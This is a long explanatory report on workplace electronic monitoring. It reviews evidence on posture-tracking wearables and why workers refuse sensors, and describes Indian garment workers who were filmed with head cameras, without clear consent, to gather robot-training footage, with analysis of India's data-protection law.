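*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found no relationship between monitoring and performance (r = −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (r = 0.11) and slightly less satisfied (r = −0.10). They also reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed (r = 0.09), which monitoring is partly meant to prevent.

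The reviews differ on task performance, but even the higher estimate, a correlation of 0.11, would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in performance between workers. The draft by Ravid and colleagues gives some support to employers who track people for safety. Monitoring for safety or administrative purposes had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, while monitoring without a stated purpose had none. However, the safety and administrative category is mixed, with examples that include police body cameras and video for job analysis.

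Monitoring aimed at the person, such as cameras and location tracking, had a correlation of 0.19 with task performance, against 0.01 for monitoring aimed at the task itself. But in six samples that compared more and less invasive systems, the more invasive ones were associated with worse performance (−0.22). Ravid and colleagues call a system more invasive if it collects more kinds of data, follows individuals more closely or gives workers less control. With so few studies, the two results are hard to reconcile.

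Monitoring did the least harm to workers' attitudes when employers explained it openly and gave workers some control over how and when it happened. More control was associated with a stronger sense of fairness (0.26), and more openness with higher job satisfaction (0.38). Only two samples looked at openness and stress, too few to analyse. Öngel found that better-informed metalworkers reported more pressure, so openness may not reduce stress.

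Neither review is mainly about factories. Half of the studies in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres. In one laboratory experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress (0.00), but workplace studies did (0.16), so the laboratory studies probably understate the stress.

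### Do posture alerts work?

Posture alerts are closer to what Nissan and Toyota use. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial wearable system with eight vehicle manufacturing workers during regular shifts for up to ten workdays. The system sounded and vibrated when a worker's trunk moved too far. "Poor" postures became less frequent on the first day of feedback, but the benefit then shrank, possibly because the novelty wore off.

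A longer trial, with 32 workers and up to six weeks of use, found no improvement in posture in the first days of feedback or later, although the workers said the system made them more aware of their posture. They found it easy to use, but some noticed inconsistent alerts.

The most favourable result is from Luna and colleagues (2026), who had four factory workers wear small chest cameras and used AI to identify unsafe back and shoulder movements. The workers received a short handout on good posture and then watched a two-minute clip each day. Unsafe bends quickly became less frequent for most of them, according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the research, *Evaluation of artificial‐intelligence‐enhanced video feedback*. A daily clip may work better than a buzzer because the worker can see what went wrong, but a study of four people is too small to establish that. Fewer unsafe bends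 also don't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

Inaccurate monitoring could partly explain the disappointing results. The camera system that Papoutsakis and colleagues tested was usually wrong when it reported a strong forward bend. Workers who get mostly false alarms have good reason to ignore them.

Alerts also leave the correction to the worker, who has to remember it hundreds of times a shift while the low bin stays where it is. Cameras may be more useful for showing engineers which bins to raise, which would not require running the cameras all year. Nissan says it sometimes modifies workstations after a flag, but it has not published how often it does so instead of coaching the employee.

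### Does it matter who sees the data?

Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who's watching you?*, gave 886 employees descriptions of software that monitors their work. The descriptions varied in who could see and use the data (the employee alone or the manager as well), how much work the software saved, and whether the works council supported it. When managers had access, participants felt their privacy was invaded more, were more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept the system, according to *Article published* (2025), a summary from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

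These were reactions to imagined situations, so they don't show whether private feedback would prevent more injuries, but they are consistent with older research. *Monitoring what and how* (2015) found that close monitoring through cameras, phone recording and similar means was associated with lower job satisfaction and less commitment to the employer. Workers' attitudes were also worse when the monitoring focused on individuals or was unpredictable.

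Keeping feedback private may not remove all the stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and almost none (−0.02) when it did not. Their analysis does not separate feedback that only the worker saw from feedback that a supervisor also saw, so it can't show which kind caused the stress.

The operators behind Bernstein's curtain wanted feedback for themselves. They put their actual output on computer screens around the line and asked engineers for a large monitor showing progress towards the shift's target. On the whiteboard outside the curtain, they kept writing smoothed figures that made every hour look steady, although engineers could see the true numbers on their own computers. The operators wanted to know at once when to adjust the line, without passers-by reading a slow hour as a failure.

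### How can a gain for the firm and a harm to privacy both be real?

A firm can measure its gain from monitoring in cars, repairs and compensation claims, but these measures leave out what workers lose when a camera records them. If Invisible AI's figures are correct, safety incidents fell by 36 per cent, which saved the carmaker money and spared some workers an injury. The same system also gave supervisors searchable, time-stamped video and a score for how closely each operator followed the standard method, and the fall in injuries does not make that record less detailed.

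The gains and losses can also fall on different people. Suppose software flags the unusual way an operator with an old shoulder injury reaches for a part, and a manager moves them to a job they like less. The firm's average injury rate may improve, but that does not help the operator.

A system can also intrude on workers and achieve nothing, as the studies of fading posture alerts suggest. Proof of a gain would therefore not settle whether tracking is acceptable. Employers also need to know how much of the gain they could get with less observation, which a before-and-after figure from one plant cannot show.

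### What would a sound trial compare?

A factory could answer much of this by randomly assigning whole production lines to one of four groups. Assigning lines is better than assigning individuals because people on the same line share equipment and talk to each other.

- Lines that continue with their usual safety practice.
- Lines where an ergonomist inspects each station and improves it, without any tracking.
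- Lines where the tracking system alerts only the worker.
- Lines where the same alerts also go to managers.

Comparing private alerts with the ergonomist's visits would show whether tracking adds anything to ordinary prevention. Comparing the two groups with alerts would show how managers' access affects safety and stress.

Researchers should record injuries, lost workdays, defect-free output, stress and how many people leave. They should also measure posture with equipment other than the vendor's, because if the vendor's system misses bends, it will look as if it had prevented them. The trial needs to run for many months, since the gains Choi and colleagues measured shrank within two weeks. Removing the system at the end, as Bernstein hoped to do, would show whether any effect depended on it.

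Injuries are rare enough that such a trial must be large. Suppose that 6 in 100 workers are injured each year and that tracking really cuts this by 36 per cent, to 3.84 in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the number of workers needed in each group for one year is roughly:

7.84 × (0.06 + 0.0384) / (0.06 − 0.0384)² ≈ 1,650

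The factor 7.84 reflects the chosen levels of certainty. Two groups would need about 3,300 workers, slightly more than the 3,200 people at Nissan's Canton plant. Assigning whole lines at random would raise the number further, because colleagues on a line face similar hazards. A trial measuring output, posture or stress would need far fewer people, since every worker provides a measurement. To study injuries, a company could combine several plants or run the trial for longer. Nissan could begin at Smyrna by installing the cameras on a few lines at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the lines still waiting.

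## Why do some workers refuse, and how?

A trial like this depends on workers who let researchers record them, and some don't. Refusal covers anyone who turns down a recording or a device, openly or by quietly not using it. It takes four main forms:

- **Declining to enrol.** A worker says no when researchers or an employer ask for volunteers.
- **Quietly not using the device.** A worker accepts the sensor but leaves it in a locker or takes it off for part of the shift.
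- **Rejecting one device and accepting another.** Workers turn down smart glasses, for example, but use a screen that does the same job.
- **Collective refusal.** Workers act together, through a union or an informal understanding on the line, so that nobody has to say no alone.

Most of the evidence comes from research projects, where ethics rules require consent. An employer's fixed camera films everyone at the workstation without their consent, and whether an employee can lawfully object depends on the country and the courts.

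### Six refusals at a Danish brewery

*Development and Implementation of 'Just Right' Physical Behavior in Industrial Work* (Lerche, Mathiassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to make jobs at a Danish brewery healthier. The researchers' "Goldilocks Work Principle" holds that a working day should contain a "just right" mix of sitting, standing and moving. The workers moved boxes of bottles, assembled pallets and labelled bottles that the company's robots couldn't handle. In workshops, they designed five changes to their work, such as sitting down to fold cardboard and swapping tasks more often.

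To measure the effect, the researchers asked workers to wear a motion sensor on the thigh and a heart-rate monitor on the chest for four days. Workers did their usual tasks on two days and the modified tasks on the other two. They were supposed to keep the equipment on around the clock so that it would also record their sleep and free time.

Six workers refused to wear the sensors, mainly because they feared management might use the data against them. The researchers had tried several times to assure them that this could not happen. The research centre kept its data on a protected drive with limited access and anonymised individual records.

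The brewery's day and evening teams had 26 eligible workers, of whom 20 provided data at the start and 15 took part in the follow-up measurements. Nine of these 15 wore the motion sensor and six refused. The refusal rate was therefore 40 per cent, but with only 15 people its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 16 to 68 per cent. Dividing by 20 or 26 would give 30 or 23 per cent, but would count people who were absent from the follow-up as if they had agreed to wear a sensor.

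At least five of the six refusers still rated their fatigue, pain and energy after both kinds of working day, since 14 of the 15 workers did so. They were willing to tell the researchers how much their backs hurt, but not to have their bodies continuously recorded.

### Smart glasses at LEGO

Workers who measured bricks for quality control in a project at the LEGO Group rejected one device and accepted another. The embossed logo may be the only sign of which way round a nearly symmetrical brick is, according to Belo, Fender and colleagues (2019) in *Digital Assistance for Quality Assurance*. The researchers wanted software to recognise the brick and show the worker where to measure.

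The designers showed workers smart glasses, projections and displays. The workers rejected the glasses and preferred ordinary computer displays (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025, *Participatory AI*). The team then built a display into the tabletop. When a worker put a brick down, the software recognised it and arrows showed the measuring points. A later prototype needed only a phone or tablet camera on a stand (Evangelista Belo, Wissing and colleagues, 2023, *CADTrack*).

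Elmqvist and colleagues give no reason for the workers' choice, so it can't be counted as a privacy protest. The glasses may have been uncomfortable or unnecessary. They also had a technical drawback, because the software was much worse at recognising a brick in someone's hand than one lying on the table.

Whatever the motive, the choice reduced the data collected about people. Glasses that recognise bricks need a camera that turns with the wearer's head and can film colleagues, while a fixed camera above a table records mostly bricks and hands. The refusal also cost the company little, since workers turned down a demonstration model before anyone had bought a fleet of glasses. The team did not follow the workers over time, so it is not clear whether they would have kept using the table or the phone.

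### Refusing together

A worker who refuses alone is easy to notice in a team of 15, and a manager may suspect that the person has something to hide. If the whole team refuses, nobody stands out. Operators in the phone factory Bernstein studied did this informally by posting a lookout and hiding their faster methods from managers. The Turkish metalworkers' union openly opposed wearable location trackers in 2020, and some Indian garment workers have resisted head cameras.

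Elmqvist and colleagues compared the LEGO project with four others, in schools, creative work, Wikipedia and farming. They concluded that workers' influence is fragile when it depends on a single project or a technology provider's goodwill, and that it needs support from bodies such as unions and professional associations. They also cite research arguing that people sometimes need ways to resist an AI system, because taking part in a design workshop gives them little power if the designers can ignore them.

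Collective refusal disadvantages workers who want the device. Someone with an old back injury might welcome posture alerts that the rest of the team considers intrusive. A union can reduce this problem by opposing the employer's access to the data rather than the sensor itself.

### How many workers say no?

The best figures come from a large Danish study of manual workers in cleaning, manufacturing and transport. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers invited employees at 15 workplaces to wear a thigh sensor much like the one at the brewery. They worked with a large labour union to recruit participants, according to *A comparison of standard and compositional data analysis*. The table shows participation at three stages. Data for the first two come from *Objectively Measured Sitting and Standing in Workers*, and data for the third come from *On the health paradox of occupational and leisure-time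 physical activity*.

| Stage | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part, out of everyone invited | 1,119 of 2,107 | 53% |
| Took part in the sensor measurements, out of eligible manual workers who had agreed | 755 of 901 | 84% |
| Wore a heart-rate monitor, out of those with valid movement data | 521 of 662 | 79% |

Most of the people who did not take part dropped out at the invitation stage, so reporting only the 84 per cent would leave them out. Not all of them refused; some may have ignored the invitation or been off sick. The rates also combine manufacturing with the other two sectors.

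The 84 per cent figure is also the fairest one to compare with the brewery, where 60 per cent wore the sensors, because both figures leave out people who never joined. Union involvement could explain part of the difference, but so could chance, because the brewery study had so few participants.

Quiet non-use is harder to count. Researchers who study wearables usually report a compliance rate, the share of days or participants with enough data. In a 2018 study of American hospital workers, described in *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers*, researchers counted a day if a sensor had recorded for more than half of the measurement period. They calculated the rate only among people who had agreed to wear that sensor. If 60 of 100 workers agree and 80 per cent of them comply, the compliance rate is 80 per cent, but only 48 of the 100 have usable data.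 Compliance in the hospital study fell slightly as the weeks passed.

### What reasons do workers give?

Fear of management was the main concern at the brewery, and privacy is the main concern in surveys. Tindale, Chiu and colleagues (2022) collected 344 responses from employees and managers in British Columbia, Canada, for *Wearable Biosensors in the Workplace*. The main risks respondents named were loss of privacy, misuse of data and excessive oversight. Only 13 respondents worked in manufacturing, and 95 per cent said their workplace did not use body sensors, so most were imagining the situation.

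Their answers depended heavily on who would get the data. Eighty-two per cent said an employee's sensor data should not go to a new employer, but only 24 per cent said they would refuse to share body-sensor data anonymously for purposes such as science or safety policy.

Safety staff expect similar objections. Schall, Sesek and Cavuoto (2018), in *Barriers to the Adoption of Wearable Sensors in the Workplace*, surveyed 952 safety and ergonomics professionals in the United States, 244 of them in manufacturing. Privacy was the concern they mentioned most often, and 23 of them used the words "big brother". The second most common concern was that workers would not wear the devices as instructed, possibly in retaliation for the loss of privacy. Respondents in manufacturing also often mentioned that sensors might break. Only about 3 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and the survey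 covers safety staff's expectations rather than workers' actual behaviour.

About half of these professionals owned a fitness tracker, and three-quarters of the owners wore it at work, mostly to count their steps. They evidently had no objection to wearing a sensor they controlled. In *Implementing sensor technology applications for workplace health promotion*, workers in physically demanding jobs also wanted control over their own data. They wanted sensors to measure physical strain, heat, noise and fatigue, and were willing to share data with health and safety experts.

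Construction workers resist location tracking because it could reveal when they are idle, according to Houghton, Martinetti and Majumdar (2024), in *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*.

Workers also refuse equipment for reasons unrelated to data, such as discomfort. Some of the hospital workers opted out because the sensors were uncomfortable or irritated their skin, though those who refused a badge that recorded features of their speech did so for privacy. Many of the brewery workers stopped using a new chair because it was uncomfortable. Some of the Canadian respondents worried that a body sensor could get caught in machinery.

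Workers also abandon devices that do little for them. Houghton and colleagues describe three fishermen who drowned off the coast of Scotland in 2016 when their boat flooded. The crew had turned off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. False alarms from a posture sensor could also lead workers to turn it off, even if its data isn't shared with anyone.

Workers are more likely to accept tracking when the benefit is obvious. *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers* (Friedrich, Schick and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that workers readily accepted wearables for preventing heat stress, which can make them ill within hours. It also warns about trust, citing a study in which seasonal farmworkers' main reason for not reporting heat symptoms was fear that the farm would not rehire them.

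### What refusal does to the data

Refusal distorts an average if the refusers differ from the workers who take part. Suppose a factory measures physical strain on a scale from 0 to 100 in a department of 20 people. Fourteen take part and average 40. Six refuse, and they would have averaged 55 because they do the heaviest jobs. The true average for the department is:

(14 × 40 + 6 × 55) / 20 = (560 + 330) / 20 = 44.5

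The factory would report 40 and underestimate the strain by 4.5 points. If it redesigns jobs only when the average is above 42, it would leave the department alone when its own rule calls for action. The size of the error is the share of workers who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups:

0.30 × (55 − 40) = 4.5

Measuring the same 14 people for another month would not reduce the error, because neither the refusal rate nor the difference between the groups would change. With the brewery's refusal rate of 40 per cent and the same difference between the groups, the error would be 6 points. If the refusers had the lighter jobs, the factory would overestimate the strain instead of underestimating it.

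In practice, nobody knows the refusers' scores. The factory can still calculate the limits by assuming that all six would have scored 0 or all six would have scored 100:

lowest possible average = (560 + 0) / 20 = 28

highest possible average = (560 + 600) / 20 = 58

This range is wide, but it is honest about what 14 measurements can show about 20 people.

The same error can make a useless system look successful. If all 20 workers wear sensors in the first month, their average strain is 44.5. If six then drop out, the average falls to 40, an apparent improvement of 10 per cent, although nobody's work has become easier. An employer who compares strain before and after introducing a system should therefore include only people measured both times, and say how many dropped out.

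Quietly not wearing a sensor can distort an individual's record too. Suppose a worker's strain is 40 for six hours of a shift and 70 for two hours of heavy lifting, an average of 47.5. If she takes the sensor off for the lifting because it gets in the way, her record will show an average of 40. The day would still count as compliant under the rule in the hospital study, because she wore the sensor for more than half the shift.

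Researchers can check for some of these differences. In the large Danish study, participants and non-participants reported similar personal characteristics, jobs and pain, according to *Work-Time Compositions of Physical Behaviors and Trajectories of Sick Leave*. Those factors are therefore less likely to have caused a large error, though the two groups could still have differed in how much they trusted their employers. The brewery researchers could compare the pain ratings of wearers and refusers because nearly everyone filled in the questionnaire. Lerche and colleagues acknowledge that the workers who took part may have had a more positive attitude to the changes than those who did not.

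### Misunderstanding or sound judgement?

Employers often treat refusal as a communication problem, and some evidence supports this view. More than 75 per cent of respondents in the Canadian survey said it was extremely important for employers to tell employees how they would use the data and who would see it. Tindale and colleagues also mention earlier reports that employees who were hesitant about voluntary health tracking became less sensitive over time and came to see its benefits. *Wearables for Industrial Work Safety* (Svertoka, Saafi and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier research on the social obstacles to industrial wearables, which include a lack of technical skills, which training could address, but also the confidentiality of data.

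The brewery is a good test because the workers did receive an explanation. If the safeguards worked as described, the six refusers were wrong about this study, but they had no way to check a protected drive at a research centre in Copenhagen. The researchers had chosen the department in discussions with management, and the team leader belonged to the local group that encouraged workers to wear the sensors. It would have been hard for workers to distinguish the research from the company.

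They also had little to gain. By the time of the follow-up, the changes to the work were already in place, and a worker could benefit from them without wearing anything. Suppose a worker values taking part at 50 euros, for instance because she is curious about her heart rate, and that losing her job would cost her 20,000 euros. Refusing makes sense if she thinks the chance that the data will cost her the job is higher than:

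50 / 20,000 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

A worker can believe that the researchers are sincere and still think the risk is higher than they say, because managers and company policies change. More information can persuade her only if it concerns something more reliable than the company's stated good intentions, such as a system that never sends her data to the company.

Other evidence suggests that power over the data matters more than misunderstanding. Wolff and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept monitoring software when managers could see the results, even though every participant received a description of the system. In Öngel's survey, the metalworkers who understood their systems best reported the most pressure. The farmworkers who hid their symptoms did so because they worried about who decides on next season's jobs, not because they misunderstood heat illness.

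Some workers who refuse may overestimate what a sensor can detect, or turn down a device that would have protected them. There is limited evidence that employers use safety data to punish workers, so a worker who refuses is usually acting on a possibility rather than a known case. But the employer controls both the data and the job, and a worker who later learns that its assurance was false cannot take the recording back. Schall and colleagues suggest that wearables may work better if employees don't share their data with the employer at all. That would address the brewery workers' main fear more directly than more explanation would.

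## What happened when Indian garment workers were asked to wear cameras?

In March and April 2026, tailors and helpers at two garment factories near Delhi wore cameras on their heads without knowing who wanted the footage or why. A startup called Egolab.AI was collecting it to train robots. The brewery researchers in Denmark, by contrast, told workers what the sensors were for.

Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Indian news site Scroll identified one of the factories and obtained Egolab's company documents for *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. The news site openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers at both factories, along with supervisors, managers and human-resources staff. openDemocracy's report also appeared in The India Forum as *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026).

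### Free reports in return for footage

Raghav Samani, 19, and Varun Pareek, 18, founded Egolab in January 2026. In their documents, they set a target of recording 100 million hours of head-camera footage from 100 million factory workers. By 2027 they wanted recordings from every major Indian state and from industries including textiles, cars, chemicals and steel. Egolab planned to package the footage for robot makers, and listed Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI among them.

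Factories that let Egolab film would receive a free "labour efficiency report". In a sample report, workers were idle for an average of 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees in lost output. The report compared the "best worker" with the "worst worker" and ranked the factory against others. According to the sample, workers spent 51 per cent of their idle time socialising, and people from different stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 2 between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. Workers who didn't wear a camera could therefore still be included in the analysis if they stopped to talk to someone who did.

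Ken India, a textile manufacturer in Maharashtra, used Egolab's devices in March. That month Build AI, an American company that also collects head-camera footage, bought Egolab. Samani put the price at "seven figures". Edward Xu, 19, and Jonathan Jia, 21, run Build AI, which Xu says has $22 million from three Californian investors. On 4 April Samani and Pareek registered Build AI's Indian arm in Bengaluru.

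### Why do robot developers want the footage?

Robots can weld and spray-paint, but they struggle to sew because cloth folds and slips. Language models learned from the huge amount of text already on the internet, but robot developers have no comparable stock of recordings of skilled handwork.

Developers can get such data by having a person steer a robot remotely or do the task with a gripper that mimics a robot's hand. Both methods work well but are expensive and hard to scale up. Training a robot in a computer simulation costs less, but the simulated objects do not have quite the weight or softness of real ones. Jigar Kumar Patel, a robotics engineer, told openDemocracy that simulators are improving but "we are not there yet".

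Head cameras are cheaper because workers produce the footage while doing a job they are already paid to do. Spandan Roy, a robotics researcher in Hyderabad, told Scroll that developers note from such video how objects move, what angles the joints of the hand take and what people say, then train the robot on these records. Developers want footage from many factories because a robot trained on more varied work copes better with new situations.

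Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend between $1.5 billion and $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage. If the lower sum buys the lower number of hours, the price is:

$1.5 billion / 100 million hours = $15 per hour

The two upper figures work out to $50 per hour. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at one of the factories, earned 15,108 rupees a month for eight-hour shifts, or about 73 rupees (less than 80 US cents) an hour over 26 working days. The laboratories' spending would also have to cover cameras, processing and the collectors' profit, and the estimate's range is so wide that it is little more than a guess. Even so, the footage could be worth many times what the tailor earns while making it.

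### Two weeks at Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel

Pearl Global Industries employs more than 30,000 people in five countries and supplies Zara, Gap and Primark, among others. Pearl Apparel is a separate company with 500 to 600 workers. openDemocracy reported that workers at both companies had to wear the headgear for two weeks in late March and early April.

At Pearl Global, a team of six to ten young people came each day and fitted cameras on workers in production, finishing and packing across five floors. The team collected and recharged the cameras afterwards. Workers at both factories received a carton of mango drink.

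Workers heard several explanations for the cameras. Human-resources staff told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A human-resources manager at Pearl Apparel, whose own superiors had not explained the cameras, told workers that the footage would train other workers. The camera team spoke of "output and time calculation". At Pearl Global, visiting executives said they wanted to know what workers did during their shifts and for how long. One worker told Scroll, "There are cameras in the factory. Why not use those?"

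At Pearl Apparel, a young tailor whom openDemocracy calls Ankush Yadav and his friends opened a camera, took out the memory card and put it in a phone. They found three-minute clips that showed their hands and their work and had recorded everything they said. Workers there began telling managers that the cameras were for AI. Many workers at Pearl Global realised this only after a video of them at their sewing machines spread online in April and viewers commented on automation.

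The cameras' batteries sat near the temples and grew hot, and several workers complained of headaches. One Pearl Global worker could not speak privately to a spouse during the shift and sometimes switched the camera off. Others took it off to go to the toilet and did not put it back on. Some kept taking it off and putting it back on to spoil the footage and the productivity analysis.

Veena Devi, who worked at Pearl Apparel, took her camera off but put it back on each time her supervisor insisted. Senior managers phoned to ask why workers were not wearing the cameras for the whole shift. A mid-level manager said that "not even one worker wore it all eight hours". Because so many workers took their cameras off, a worker without one did not stand out as the brewery refusers might have.

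### What Egolab promised

Egolab's documents contain assurances that differ from what workers experienced.

| Egolab's statement | Workers' account |
|---|---|
| Workers volunteer to take part. | Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody obtained their consent, verbally or in writing. |
| Workers can withdraw at any time. | Devi told openDemocracy that her supervisor asked her "again and again" to wear the camera. |
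| Workers feel valued for contributing to AI. | Supervisors and managers gave other reasons or none, and several workers said they learned about robots from others. |
| Egolab blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. | The clips on the memory cards contained the workers' conversations. |

Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, told Scroll that the company had obtained consent to use the device "in our own way". He did not explain what that meant or answer further calls. Egolab, Build AI and both factories did not answer reporters' written questions.

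The workers' evidence contradicts the first two statements. It does not disprove the promise about voices, because Egolab could have removed the sound before selling the footage. Build AI had already published a large dataset without sound, *Egocentric-100K*, in December 2025. But a worker wearing the camera could not check what would happen to the recording later, and anyone who held the memory card could listen to it first, as Yadav and his friends did.

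The two investigations differ on some details. Workers told Scroll that two executives brought the devices in the first week of April and asked them to wear the cameras for one week, from 10 am to 4 pm. openDemocracy describes a larger team and a two-week trial that began in late March. At Pearl Apparel, workers received the cameras at around 9 am and returned them at 5:30 pm. Executives may have announced a one-week period, and hours may have varied between floors and factories.

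They also differ on working hours. Scroll reports 12-hour shifts, six days a week, for 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month, while Kumar described eight-hour shifts with a little overtime. The hourly pay is similar, though, at roughly 64 to 96 rupees in Scroll's account and 73 in Kumar's. The reports agree on the most important points, that nobody told workers about the robots and that the cameras could pick up their conversations.

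### Why did the trials end?

The companies have not explained why the trials stopped. openDemocracy writes that both factories "quietly shelved" them after two weeks.

Non-cooperation is a plausible reason the filming ended, because an analysis of idle time needs cameras that stay on. But strikes over low pay were also spreading through Delhi's industrial belt. Workers at Pearl Global stopped work for more than an hour, and the next morning over a thousand of them refused to enter the factory. They went back after the company agreed to pay the state's new minimum wage, which was 35 per cent higher. The filming then continued for a day or two, but workers increasingly left the devices off.

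The workers made the footage less useful, but the published evidence cannot show that their refusal ended the trials. The trials may instead have ended because the viral video embarrassed the factories, because overheating batteries made the devices unusable, or because Egolab had finished a two-week trial.

### The wider trade, and people who accept it

Like Egolab, the technology company Objectways gathers footage of Indian factory workers. It operates in Karur, a town in southern India, and gathers the footage for sale to AI developers. In October 2026 NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* described men handing out cameras and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile factory in the town.

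Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, was packing aprons at Texworth. She had now been told three times to wear a camera, and she learned what it was for from NPR's reporter. She earns $90 a month working six days a week, from about 9 am to 6 pm.

*The Guardian* found similar arrangements at other factories, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*. The companies collecting the data paid the factories and asked management for permission, while the workers said they received no extra pay. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers were filmed.

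Other people know they are making training data and accept the work for the money. Objectways employs staff to record household tasks in a mock kitchen, bathroom and bedroom. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026) describes one worker picking up plates and opening a bottle with robotic pincers fitted with cameras. The pincers help with a weakness of ordinary head-camera footage, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A robot that learned to grip steel plates firmly could shatter a ceramic plate.

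Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, 25, films herself slicing mangoes at home with a smartphone strapped to her head. She earns just over two dollars for an hour of video, according to *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP story in Dawn, whereas Kirubakaran's pay works out at roughly 38 cents an hour. In Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story, *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, a recorder asks, "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?"

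Someone filming at home can also choose when to record and what to keep out of the picture. But being paid to film does not guarantee a worker a contract. The American staffing company Instawork hired market vendors in Bengaluru to film their work for robot training, and Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that contracts were lacking. Without one, a vendor would find it hard to prove what she had agreed to or to stop later uses of the footage.

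It is uncertain how much the footage threatens Indian jobs. Ravi Shankar, chief executive of Objectways, told NPR that he expects AI robots to cost more than human labour in India. He says his Indian clients want them for jobs that are hard to fill, such as tapping rubber trees or removing chilli stems. Several workers at Pearl Global doubted that a robot could sew a coat. But developers outside India also receive the footage, and robots may make financial sense sooner in countries with higher wages.

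### Is the footage personal data?

Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, argues that head-camera footage does not fit traditional ideas of personal data. "It doesn't matter whose hand is making a cloth," she told Scroll. A robot developer does not need the tailor's name, and nobody can trace a robot's skill or a lost job back to one tailor's recording. She concludes that India's data-protection law does not cover the footage.

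The Pearl Global trial is a poor fit for that argument. Each camera had a serial number, and the team wrote it down next to the identification number that the factory had given the worker. Anyone with access to both that list and the personnel file could find the name of the person who had worn a particular camera:

camera serial number → worker's factory number → worker's name

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, India's main data-protection law, treats data as personal if someone can identify the person concerned from the data or in relation to it. On a plain reading, the footage met that definition at least while the list existed. The efficiency report also depended on identifying workers, since a factory cannot act on the habits of the "worst worker" without knowing who that is.

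Destroying the list would make it harder to link footage to a worker, but might not make it impossible. Build AI's public dataset has a separate folder for each worker in each factory, with numbers instead of names. It contains 100,405 hours of video, an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,200 workers. Seven hours of video showing someone's hands, workstation and colleagues could be enough for a co-worker to recognise them, though the low resolution and lack of sound make this harder. The dataset predates the Pearl trials, so it shows how Build AI organises footage but not what happened to the Pearl recordings.

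Kapoor's argument is stronger about what happens after the recording. Once developers have trained a robot on thousands of people's footage, removing one tailor's name does not help tailors whose jobs the robot can do.

### Collective data rights

Kapoor wants collective data rights, which would let workers decide as a group how others may use data about their work. Individual consent does little to protect people when the harm does not depend on whose data the developer has. If a robot developer needs footage from 50 tailors in a factory of 1,000, it can get everything it needs even if 950 refuse, and all 1,000 then face the same robot.

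The same problem makes it hard for one worker to bargain. In Build AI's public dataset, the average worker's share of the footage is:

7.06 / 100,405 ≈ 0.00007, or 0.007 per cent

If one worker threatened to withdraw their share of the footage, the company would lose almost nothing. Together, all the workers in a factory or industry could ask for payment, a limit on resale or a promise about jobs, because their footage would be harder to replace.

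There are good objections to collective rights. A group could stop people like Sriramyachandra from earning money they want. Buyers could also go to the many factories where workers have no organisation. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) cites All India Trade Union Congress figures that 80 million of 670 million workers have employment protections. A collective right would also need someone entitled to exercise it, and the 2023 Act gives its rights to individuals.

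One answer to the first objection is to require both kinds of consent, so that the group negotiates the conditions for filming and each worker can still refuse. This would protect workers from pressure by colleagues as well as by the employer, but it would do little about competition from unorganised factories.

### What does Indian law require?

Egolab said its collection complied with the 2023 Act. That meant little, because the Act's provisions on consent, notice and workers' rights over their data were not yet in force during the trials. They take effect in mid-May 2027.

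Until then, rules from 2011 apply to sensitive personal data, such as health information. According to *Negotiating digitalised workplaces*, a guide for Indian unions from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, employers must let workers decline to provide this data and must name an officer to handle complaints within a month. It is doubtful that the rules cover a video of someone sewing. Shruti Narayan, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, told openDemocracy that companies are collecting the data "in a regulatory vacuum".

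From May 2027, a company that relies on consent will have to be able to prove that it gave the worker notice and that she agreed. Consent obtained in Egolab's "own way", with no record of what workers heard, would be hard to defend. Storing data also counts as processing it, so a company that still holds footage of identifiable workers then will need a legal basis for keeping it.

However, an employer may not need consent. Section 7(i) of the Act allows the use of personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect the employer from loss or liability. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing employee related data Where are the potential boundaries* (2026) lists a third case, in which an employee seeks a service or benefit.

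The exemption may apply differently to the two uses of the Pearl footage. A factory could plausibly argue that measuring idle time is an employment purpose. Robot training fits the exemption less easily, because a tailor can do her job without it and the buyer is not her employer. A factory might reply that wearing the camera had become part of the job. Courts had not settled what the exemption covers when Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wrote its guide, which urges unions to press for a narrow reading that excludes performance monitoring.

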